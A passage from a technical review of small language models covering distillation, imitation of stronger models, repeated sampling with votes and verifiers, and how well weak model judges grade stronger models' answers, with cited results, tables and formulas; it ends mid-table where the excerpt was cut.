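A newer paper, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), tested a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B. A modified form of on-policy distillation raised its score on AIME 2024 from 10 to more than 41 within 150 training updates, while reinforcement learning reached about 25 after 150 updates and 35 after 240. The ordinary form of on-policy distillation was less dependable. On a set of logic puzzles, a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with it improved, collapsed halfway through training, and then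 recovered without reaching its teacher's score. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes the modified form, so it should be repeated independently.

Again, the researchers had trained the teachers with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. It seems more efficient to do the compute-intensive search once, in a large model, and pass the results on to small ones. That leaves the largest model without a teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to get around this by combining signals from several weaker models, a form of weak supervision, which a later section discusses.

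### Copying the style without the knowledge

A small model trained on a stronger model's answers can pick up its style without gaining its knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. The broad dataset contained about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

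The researchers also tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of questions on topics Wikipedia covers. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of this test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
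| Imitation of this task | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Broad imitation made both models worse at the test, and adding more of the same data didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

Training had changed the model's style a great deal. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. In one example, the best imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers with no training in the subject could easily miss that error. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends, so using a model as the judge didn't solve the problem.

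The scores may exaggerate both the harm and the gain, because the test counts only exact matches. A model that has learned to chat may put the right name inside a long sentence and get no credit, while a model trained on 6,000 short answers learns to give just the name. Those 6,000 examples could hardly have taught the model many of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues think that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly helps a model draw on knowledge it already has.

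The Qwen3 results suggest that the finding may not apply to all distillation. In the second phase, the 8-billion-parameter student practised only mathematics and code, but its score on graduate-level science rose by nearly eight points. That test has an answer key, so a more confident tone would not have raised the score. Qwen3 began with a much better base model, and its student also learned from the teacher's probabilities on the student's own attempts. Its gains were also in reasoning, whereas Natural Questions mostly tests recall. Imitation seems to be a poor way to add facts to a small model but a much better way to teach it to reason.

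### When the reasoning is too long for the student

A teacher's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, can also be a poor match for a small student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. The long traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which checks and reconsiders its work at length, and the short ones came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size that writes ordinary solutions. The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

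| Student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The four Llama students showed the same change somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The size of the teacher mattered less. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 20.4 with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 with a 72-billion-parameter one, but the 3-billion-parameter student scored practically the same with either teacher.

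Some of these gaps depend on very few questions. The five tests count equally in the average, and one, AIME, has only 30 questions. The 3-billion-parameter student answered one AIME question correctly after training on long traces and three after training on short ones. That two-question difference accounts for 1.3 of the 3.1 points between its averages, so the pattern across ten students is better evidence than any single row.

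Li and colleagues conjecture that small students lack the subject knowledge to follow long reasoning. They support this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics, which had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size. They also found that training on long traces mainly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "But", so a small student may learn to write "wait" without learning to find the mistake in its reasoning.

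Long traces also contain failed attempts. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) studied ten reasoning models and found that long failed branches made later reasoning worse, even after the model had backtracked. A student trained on such traces may learn the failures along with the recovery. Li and colleagues got better results by mixing one long trace with every four short ones, which raised the 3-billion-parameter student's average to 45.9.

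The Qwen3 models show that small students can learn to use long reasoning if they get more training. Qwen3-1.7B scored 33.2% on LiveCodeBench with reasoning on and 11.6% with it off. On AIME problems translated into many languages, it scored 36.1% and 4.9%. Shorter traces might have worked better, but the Qwen3 report doesn't include a version trained on them.

A trace can also be too short. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) tested what happens when one model reads another's reasoning, and found that a trace's value depended on which model read it. Some of the strongest models write very compressed traces, which may leave out steps that a weaker model can't fill in. The experiment didn't train any students, but it suggests that a developer should try several kinds of trace on the student rather than picking the shortest.

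### Telling a gain in style from a gain in ability

Suppose Ana's company trains a small model on a larger model's answers to 5,000 questions about leave. In a blind comparison, staff prefer the trained model's answers 70% of the time. Those answers may be more accurate, or only tidier.

To find out, the company needs questions that have known answers and are not in the training data. Some should be new questions about leave. Others should be about a topic the training didn't cover, such as travel expenses, with the relevant page of the handbook in the prompt. The old and new models answer both sets.

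If neither score rises, the staff are probably responding to style. If only the leave score rises, the model has learned that task, as LLaMA did from the 6,000 short questions, and the company may not need anything more. If both scores rise, the model seems to have become better at reading a handbook and applying its rules.

If the old model loses marks because it rambles or leaves out the unit, the new model will seem to have gained ability when it has only learned the format. The company should therefore give the old model a good prompt with a few examples, and accept a correct answer in any wording. It should also remove test questions that closely resemble training questions, as Gudibande and colleagues did before their human comparison.

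The test also has to be large enough. With 30 questions, three more correct answers raise the score by ten points, which could easily be luck. A ten-point gain would be much easier to trust with a few hundred questions on each subject.

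## Drawing many answers and submitting one

A language model can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. A small model that fails on one attempt may therefore succeed on another. Repeated sampling draws many answers to a question and submits one of them, and the hard part is knowing which one to submit. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so a user can combine it with any of the prompting and training methods above.

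### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that at least one of $N$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. So

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.3$, coverage is 30% for one answer, 76% for four and more than 99% for sixteen.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems generally harder than those in GSM8K. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a coverage of 82.9% with 100 answers and 98.4% with 10,000. For Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, coverage rose from 0.27% with one answer to 57% with 10,000.

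Some of this is probably luck. The benchmark counts an answer as correct if the final result matches, even if the reasoning is wrong. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 10,000 times would reach over 99.9% coverage. Brown and colleagues checked 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions by hand and found that the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. But those were solutions to GSM8K problems, which are easier, and Llama is a much better model than Pythia.

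Someone who has drawn $N$ answers and knows that $C$ of them are correct can estimate coverage for a smaller number $k$ without drawing any more. It is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain at least one correct answer:

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers among 10, the estimated coverage for three attempts is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%.

### Taking a vote

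Majority voting, or self-consistency, ignores the reasoning and submits the most common final answer. In the earlier example, Ana had 7.5 days of leave left. If her company's model answers 7.5, 6, 7.5, 24 and 7.5 in five attempts, the vote gives 7.5. This works because the correct attempts agree with one another and the wrong ones don't. Voting needs no verifier, but it does need answers that software can match, such as numbers or option letters, so it is not much use for essays.

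More samples stop helping once the vote has settled on the model's most common answer. If the model counts eight months instead of nine in most of its attempts, 6 will win, and a thousand more attempts will only make it win more reliably. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) applied voting to the MATH answers that Brown and colleagues published for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Voting accuracy stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%.

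Brown and colleagues had found much the same with three methods: a plain vote, picking the answer that a reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest improvement from any method between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.5% to 41.4%. For more than half of the problems, the samples included a correct answer but the method submitted a wrong one.

In an extreme case from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote 200 solutions to one AIME problem. The correct answer, 601, appeared once, and the wrong answer 1 appeared 124 times, so a majority vote would have chosen 1. But when the same model graded each solution, the one that reached 601 had an average score of 98%, and none that reached 1 averaged above 36%.

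### Letting a verifier choose

A verifier that accepts or rejects answers can work as a filter. The user submits one of the answers it accepts, or nothing if it rejects them all. In best-of-N, the verifier instead scores each answer and the user submits the one with the highest score, so there is always a submission.

In the AIME case, Gemini graded every solution 50 times and the software averaged the grades. If several solutions scored within five percentage points of the top average, Gemini compared them in pairs. The table shows how many questions Gemini got right with this method and with simpler ones.

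| | Questions | One attempt | Vote over 200 | Best of 200 by its own grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

A vote over 1,000 solutions scored about the same as a vote over 200, within a couple of questions. These are single runs, and the AIME row is far too small to trust alone, but choosing by the model's own grades scored higher than voting on all four tests. The grading took roughly 10,000 calls per question.

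Among questions with at least one correct solution, the grader picked a correct one more often as the number of solutions grew, which is a little surprising because it had more candidates to sort through. The paper attributes this to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct solution written clearly enough to check. Gemini 1.5 Pro was a strong model for its time, though, and a small model might not grade its own work as well.

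Reward models take less compute than repeated grading, but they can give wrong answers high scores. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One problem asks for the length of $DE$ in a triangle $DEF$ with a right angle at $E$, $EF = 7$ and $\sin D = 0.7$. One solution gave $7 / 0.7 = 10$, which is the length of the hypotenuse, $DF$. The reward model scored this answer 0.99.

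Best-of-N is especially exposed to such errors. A correct answer with score $y$ wins only if the other $N-1$ answers all score lower. Let $H(y)$ be the probability that a random answer scores below $y$, and let $Y$ be the score of a random correct answer. If there are no ties, Iyengar gives the chance of submitting a correct answer as

$$P_N = N\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y)^{N-1}\big]$$

When $N$ is large, $H(Y)^{N-1}$ is close to zero unless $Y$ is very near the top of its range, so the result depends almost entirely on the few answers with the highest scores. If those answers are wrong, drawing more answers makes best-of-N worse. The same problem arises when a model trains on a reward model's scores.

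In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons on 500 MATH problems, a plain vote got 86.8% right, while picking the answer that a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked highest got between 83.0% and 85.8%, depending on how they combined the step scores. A better reward model of the same size matched the vote. It makes sense to try a vote first and use a reward model only if it does better on questions with known answers.

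### How often a filter succeeds

Iyengar derives a formula for how often filtering leads to a correct submission. His paper is a single-author preprint that mostly reuses published outputs of older models, so the rates he measured may not hold for current ones. The formula doesn't depend on those rates and is easy to check.

Take one question that the model solves with probability $p$. The verifier has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$. A sampled answer is both correct and accepted with probability $a$, and accepted at all with probability $s$:

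$$a = tp, \qquad s = a + f(1-p)$$

The verifier rejects all $N$ answers with probability $(1-s)^N$, and then the user has nothing to submit. Otherwise the user picks one accepted answer at random, and it is correct with probability $a/s$. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

$$\text{success} = \frac{a}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big)$$

The term in brackets approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the chance of success can never exceed $a/s$. This limit is the precision from the first section, with the solve rate $p$ as the share of correct answers.

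For $p=0.3$, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, $a$ is 0.27 and $s$ is 0.34, so the ceiling is 79%. The table compares this verifier with one whose false positive rate is 0.5.

| Answers drawn | Coverage | Success, $f=0.1$ | Success, $f=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 43% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% | 44% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 44% |

The worse verifier gets almost all of its benefit from the first four answers. Drawing a thousand more would add about one percentage point.

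As the first section noted, rejecting correct answers does less damage when there are many candidates. Suppose the first verifier becomes stricter and accepts half as many answers of each kind, 45% of correct ones and 5% of wrong ones. The ceiling on success is still 79%, but approaching it takes more samples, with a success rate of 42% for four answers and 75% for sixteen.

The ceiling is a precision, so it is lower on hard questions, where fewer samples are correct. If the model solves a question only 1% of the time, the original verifier's ceiling is 8%, yet coverage passes 99% with 500 samples. Coverage can therefore approach 100% on a benchmark while the submitted answers hardly improve.

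### Why average solve rates mislead

The formula assumes that, for a given question, each answer and its verdict are independent of the others. This assumption is reasonable when every attempt starts over from the same prompt. It fails if the model sees its earlier attempts and repeats their mistakes.

It also applies to one question at a time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on MATH problems. If every problem had that solve rate, coverage with ten samples would be 96%. Iyengar used each problem's own solve rate and got 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

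Estimating coverage from the average solve rate can overstate it. Suppose a model solves half the questions 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average solve rate is 30%, which would imply 99.7% coverage with sixteen samples. The true coverage is 50%, because extra attempts don't help on the questions the model never solves. Calculating coverage or success for each question and then averaging the results avoids this error.

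Mixing in a second model helps less than one might expect, for a similar reason. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. The best mix of the two added 1.6 percentage points, but would have added about five if their failures were independent. Judges also share mistakes, which limits how much a vote among them can help.

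### When to stop drawing

In Iyengar's formula, drawing another answer never reduces success. But the formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, and often they aren't. For example, a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) added a penalty for wrong answers. They had models attempt the HumanEval programming problems until a program passed the benchmark's original tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. A correct program earned one point, a program that passed only the original tests lost points, and a model that found no passing program scored zero. When the penalty was four points, all four models in the comparison did best with five attempts or fewer, even though the experiment did not penalize computation. When the penalty was high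 enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

Later attempts are riskier, even though each is as good as the last, because a rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama-3.1-8B. In it, 58% of problems are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

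The first attempt has a 56% chance of giving a correct program and an 11% chance of giving a wrong one that passes the tests. If the tests reject the program, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%. The second attempt then has a 26% chance of giving a correct program and a 19% chance of giving a wrong one that passes. If the tests reject that program too, the chances on the third attempt are 15% and 21%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two rejections.

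The best number of attempts varies a good deal. The risk grew quickly with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B. It grew more slowly for the Code Llama models, so they could make more attempts when wrong programs did little harm.

### Fixed tests and stronger models

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how accurate a weak model could be with unlimited attempts. Its accuracy would be the share of correct programs among those that pass the tests, averaged over the problems. This share was lower for weaker models, and for many of them it was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no amount of sampling could close the gap with those tests.

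Iyengar used the same published programs to calculate the false positive rate of the original HumanEval tests, which is the share of wrong programs that pass, for 17 models. The rate rises as models improve, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He describes this as a replication of the earlier result, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which falls as models improve.

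Both can be true at once. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 100 programs, and all the correct ones pass.

| | Correct | Wrong | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, $f = 1.5\%$ | 10 | 90 | 1.35 | 12% |
| Strong model, $f = 31\%$ | 90 | 10 | 3.1 | 3% |

A passing program from the strong model is still the safer choice, even though the tests catch only 69% of the strong model's errors, compared with 98.5% of the weak model's.

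This is probably because a strong model's remaining errors are subtle, while a weak model often writes a program that fails on almost any input. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Model judges have the same difficulty, as in the earlier example where Qwen2.5-72B accepted far more of the wrong solutions from a strong model than from a weak one.

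Reward models seemed to follow the same pattern, but only with a fixed threshold for accepting answers. Iyengar compared wrong answers to mathematics problems from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When he set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would give.

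The retuning worked because the reward models tended to score the larger model's answers higher, right or wrong. Suppose a reward model gives the small model's wrong answers about 0.5 and its correct ones about 0.7, and gives the large model's about 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.55 then rejects most of the small model's wrong answers but accepts most of the large model's. Raising the threshold to 0.65 for the large model fixes this. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to raise, so someone has to write better tests.

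This helps anyone who has labelled answers, but is only modestly useful for oversight. Retuning requires a set of the new model's answers that are known to be correct, and those are hard to get when no one can reliably do the task. The comparison also covered only two models from one family.

Tests can also reject correct programs, as they did in the benchmark that Crupi and colleagues inspected. Brown and colleagues ran the official correct solutions to 122 competitive programming problems, and for 35 of them, some of these solutions failed the tests. Some problems allowed several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one. In a set of real software repairs, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another.

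### Filtering a single attempt

With only one answer, the formula reduces to $tp$. Filtering therefore lowers success below $p$ unless the verifier accepts every correct answer.

In Iyengar's study of software repair, an agent, meaning a model that can read files and run commands, tried to fix 492 reported problems in real programs. A language model acting as a verifier then estimated the probability that each fix was right. Submitting every first attempt solved 32.5% of the problems. Submitting only those rated above 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the filter discarded nearly a quarter of the correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

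His planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, submitting the one with the highest score did better than any fixed threshold he tried. However, the success rate again counts submitting nothing as a failure. A maintainer who has to review every fix might accept a lower success rate in return for fewer bad fixes.

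### Several small-model answers or one large-model answer

An answer from a model with 70 billion parameters takes roughly as much computation as eight or nine answers from one with 8 billion. Which model is the better choice for the same computation depends largely on the verifier. Suppose the small model solves a question 30% of the time and the large one 70%. If the better verifier in the earlier table picks from eight small-model answers, the success rate is 77%, which is higher than the large model's single attempt, but with the worse verifier it is only 44%.

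Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its 70-billion-parameter version using the same amount of computation. The small model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs, while the large one was almost always better on competitive programming. In their test of 300 software repairs, five attempts at each by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt at each by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

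Those comparisons favor repeated sampling because they measure coverage: the five DeepSeek attempts counted as a success if any of them passed the benchmark's grading tests. A programmer who doesn't yet have those tests would have to pick one of the five fixes some other way, and would sometimes pick wrongly.

The small model also has to solve the problem at least occasionally. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that extra computation could help a small model outperform one 14 times larger, but only on problems where the small model already had some success.

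Iyengar tested several rules for spending a fixed budget and compared each with the best choice in hindsight. On MATH, always using the strongest model scored about 12 percentage points below that best choice. This gap overstates the rule's weakness, because the smallest budgets didn't cover even one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, so the rule submitted nothing. With a budget equal to four small-model answers, three checked answers from the 8-billion-parameter model reached 36%. On competitive programming with real tests, the strongest-model rule scored less than one point below the best choice on average.

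The strongest model was the best choice for competitive programming when tokens from every model cost the same, but not when the price was proportional to computation.

Iyengar instead proposes running a pilot. The user draws perhaps 32 answers to each of a set of questions with known answers, measures how often each model is right and how often the verifier errs, and uses the formula to choose a plan. On new questions, some version of this method always came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. The user needs pilot questions that have known answers and resemble the real ones. The MATH test also used a simulated verifier, so the competitive programming result is more realistic.

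The system can also stop drawing answers to a question once the filter has accepted one, since under the formula more draws don't improve the odds. This used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about the same success. Using the leftover budget on unsolved questions raised success by about half a point.

Liu and colleagues report that a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion. They mostly used search, in which the small model writes several possible next steps, a process reward model keeps the best, and the small model continues from those. The table gives the percentage correct.

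| | MATH (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 512 samples | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, many samples | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, one attempt | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, many samples | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one attempt | 92.4 | 63.3 |

The 1-billion-parameter model won by four problems on MATH and lost by four on the much shorter AIME. The 3-billion-parameter model won on both, though by only two problems on AIME.

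The small models had help from reward models, some with as many as 72 billion parameters. In a smaller experiment on MATH, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 26.0% with one attempt, 39.0% with a vote and 66.2% with the reward model's guidance, so most of the improvement came from the reward model. Qwen2.5-7B scored its 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

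Running the reward model also takes computation. Liu and colleagues calculate that the 3-billion-parameter model's search used about 28% less computation than one attempt by the 405-billion-parameter model, but it is unclear whether they counted the reward model. A reward model has to read the answers it scores, and reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. If Liu and colleagues left the reward model out, even one with 7 billion parameters would bring the total to more than twice the large model's.

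The last two rows of the table compare sampling with training. With a single attempt per problem, the distilled DeepSeek model scored slightly higher on MATH than Qwen2.5-7B did with search, and solved eight more problems on AIME. Adding search raised the distilled model's scores to 95.2% on MATH and 83.3% on AIME. A developer who can get a distilled model should probably start with it and spend any remaining budget on drawing more answers from it.

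## How a weak model judges a stronger model's answer unaided

The formulas for repeated sampling take a verifier's true and false positive rates as given. When the verifier is a model, those rates depend on what it writes before its verdict and on its relevant knowledge.

### One verdict from start to finish

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers. In one example, Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the problem is to find the probability that their sum is even. Since 2 is the only even prime, the sum is even if both pick 2 (probability 1/36) or both pick an odd prime (probability 25/36). The correct answer is therefore 26/36, or 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2 and answered 25/36.

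The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question and GPT-4o's solution, but not the correct answer. Its instructions were to act as an impartial judge, look for mistakes, ignore length and formatting, explain its thinking and end with the label "correct" or "incorrect".

The judge then went through GPT-4o's steps in order. At the faulty step, it agreed that both numbers must be odd, because picking 2 would make the sum odd if the other number is odd. That reason is true, but the judge missed the case where both numbers are 2. It confirmed that 25 of the 36 pairs are odd and labeled the answer "correct". Software then read the label and recorded an acceptance.

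Very small models can fail even to write a verdict that software can read. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models as judges and checked for this first. Only one of the models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer passed.

### Solving the problem or checking the steps

A judge can solve the problem itself and compare the results, or it can check the steps of the answer it was given. Qwen2.5-72B was able to solve the question about primes. When it judged an answer from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which had listed the cases correctly but then concluded that the sum is always even, Qwen caught the contradiction and worked out 13/18. When it judged GPT-4o's tidier solution, it only followed the steps.

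Checking is easier than solving when the answer contains everything needed to test it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

Checking is much harder when an answer leaves something out. GPT-4o's solution missed a case, but all its arithmetic was right. To notice the omission, the judge had to list the cases itself, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

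The other method, comparing results, ties the judge closely to its own ability. Suppose a judge solves a question with probability $q$ and accepts only answers that match its own. Suppose also that there are $k$ equally likely wrong answers, and that the judge's mistakes are independent of the other model's. Its true positive rate $T$ and false positive rate $F$ are then

$$T = q, \qquad F = \frac{1-q}{k}$$

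With $q=0.3$ and nine wrong options, the judge accepts only about 8% of wrong answers, but it also rejects 70% of correct ones.

GPT-4o made this kind of error on a problem that the 15 models solved in 7.5% of attempts on average. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The probability that the bags end up matching is 1/3, because Bob picks from six balls and must return one of the two that share a colour. The small model Qwen2.5-3B answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

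Zhou and colleagues looked for the same error in a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts. On hard problems, 39% of its wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. The figure is approximate because another model detected the mistakes, but it suggests that comparing an answer with a faulty solution is a common cause of wrongful rejections, though not the only one.

When a question has few answer options, a judge that compares the stronger model's answer with its own can do worse than guessing. If there are three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it accepts no correct answers and about half of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With ten options, the same judge would score about 44%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy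 below 50% on hard reasoning questions with three or four options, but not on mathematics or on questions with ten options.

Judges don't usually behave like this, though. Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions, and a judge that only compared results would accept most of them only if the two models usually made the same mistake. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o wrote 482 tokens on average to solve a problem and 193 to check an answer, so it probably often checked answers without solving the problems.

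Telling the judge which method to use didn't make much difference. Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem first in one test, and to grade the solution step by step in another. In both, it still accepted more correct answers on easier problems and caught fewer errors from stronger models.

### Can a judge evaluate what it cannot solve?

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, and five of those models then judged the answers. Because the experts had marked the judges' own answers, the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

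They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a judge agrees no more often than chance and 1 when it always agrees. The table shows the results when the judge wasn't given a correct answer.

| Judge | Choosing between two answers: judge had solved the question | Judge had not | Marking one answer: judge had solved the question | Judge had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
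| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Every pair in this test had one correct and one wrong answer. Ignoring ties, a kappa of 0.78 therefore means the judge picked the correct answer about 89% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 means about 65%.

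All five judges did worse on questions they couldn't answer. Most of this gap seems to come from what the judge doesn't know, since GPT-4o's score rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it was given a correct answer written by an expert. Those questions are probably also harder in general, which might make the answers to them harder to tell apart.

Krumdick and colleagues also gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference, which pushes it towards comparing other answers with its own. When choosing between two answers, all five judges then agreed with the experts more often on questions the judge had solved, and GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions the judge hadn't solved, agreement fell for four of the five, including GPT-4o, which dropped from 0.30 to 0.16, and didn't change for the fifth. The results for marking single answers were mixed.

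An older benchmark, *JudgeBench* (2024), also tests whether judges can pick the correct answer rather than the one people prefer. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains 350 difficult pairs of answers about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and each judge sees every pair in both orders. GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, and reward models were right 59% to 64% of the time. Current models solve many more problems of this kind, so these scores are a poor guide to how well they judge.

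Krumdick and colleagues sorted questions only by whether the judge had solved them. Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of problem difficulty, the answering model's strength and the judge's strength. As problems got easier, judges accepted more of the correct answers, but they didn't consistently catch more of the wrong ones. A stronger answering model mainly made errors harder to catch.

Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers overall, and the correlation was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. It was above 0.9 for mathematics problems that the 15 models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts. On harder problems, where only 20% to 30% of attempts succeeded, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On easy problems, where over 90% of attempts succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could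 both solve nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten percentage points.

The drop in every row of the table, the strong correlation on medium problems, and the rejections caused by faulty solutions all suggest that a judge's own ability limits how well it can judge. Several results count against a strict limit, though. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B did better than chance at choosing between answers to questions they had got wrong. A judge can also catch a contradiction or an arithmetic error without knowing the right answer. The primes example shows that a judge can miss an error in a problem it can solve.

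Being able to solve a problem helps a judge a great deal, but it is neither necessary nor enough. This is only mildly encouraging for oversight, because the errors a judge can catch without solving the problem are mostly the kind that weak models make. When GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B filtered a strong model's answers, Qwen did nearly as well as GPT-4o, but only because neither helped much. Filtering raised accuracy by at most about ten points.

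Judges that reason at length also catch fewer errors when the answers come from stronger models. Zhou and colleagues found this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, although these two judges, unlike the others, caught more errors as problems got easier.

Small judges can also struggle on tasks that require little problem-solving. Most of Biskupski and Kleber's tasks asked the judge to recognise unwanted output, such as instructions for something illegal. They scored judges with F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1. Of the models with up to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-7B reached their cut-off of 0.85. Size didn't fully explain the results, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 missed the stricter cut-off of 0.9 for larger models. One person labelled all the answers, so the scores measure agreement with that person's labels.

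### Order, length and style

Some errors have little to do with whether the judge can solve the problem. A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first, or the longer one. Zheng and colleagues measured both effects in the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench. They gave each judge pairs of similar answers, then swapped the order. To test the effect of length, they took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made each answer longer without adding information.

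| Judge | Same choice after swapping the order | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
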